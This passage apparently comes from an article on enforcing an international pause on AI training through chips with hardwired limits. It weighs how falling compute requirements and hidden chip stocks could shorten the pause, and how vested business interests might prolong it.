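If training a model takes 100,000 chips now and the number needed falls threefold each year, 10,000 hidden chips would be enough after about two years. If it takes 500,000 chips, which might be enough for a model well beyond Astra, that would take about three and a half years. Even in the second case, for the pause to stay enforceable for ten years, the number of chips needed could fall by a factor of no more than about 1.5 a year. Recent rates have been higher, but a pause would slow the experiments behind them, and a shrinking stock of training chips would make it easier to notice 10,000 missing from the count. The researchers themselves say the length of the pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Restrictions on research, like those in MIRI's draft, would help the pause last but would be harder to enforce.

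A hardwired pause would at least end slowly. If the agreement collapsed late in the decade, a government would have to restart production of training chips before it could race at full speed, and its rivals could probably see this. The researchers also suggest international "scientific preserves" for declared and open research using training-capable chips. These would be a good place to test whether stronger models met the conditions for relaxing the limit.

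The businesses that grew up around the pause might not want those tests to succeed. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that, without regulation, the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists. Data-centre owners who had bought chips with one model built in would lose much of their investment when a better model appeared. Both groups would have money to spend on prolonging the pause after the reasons for it had gone.
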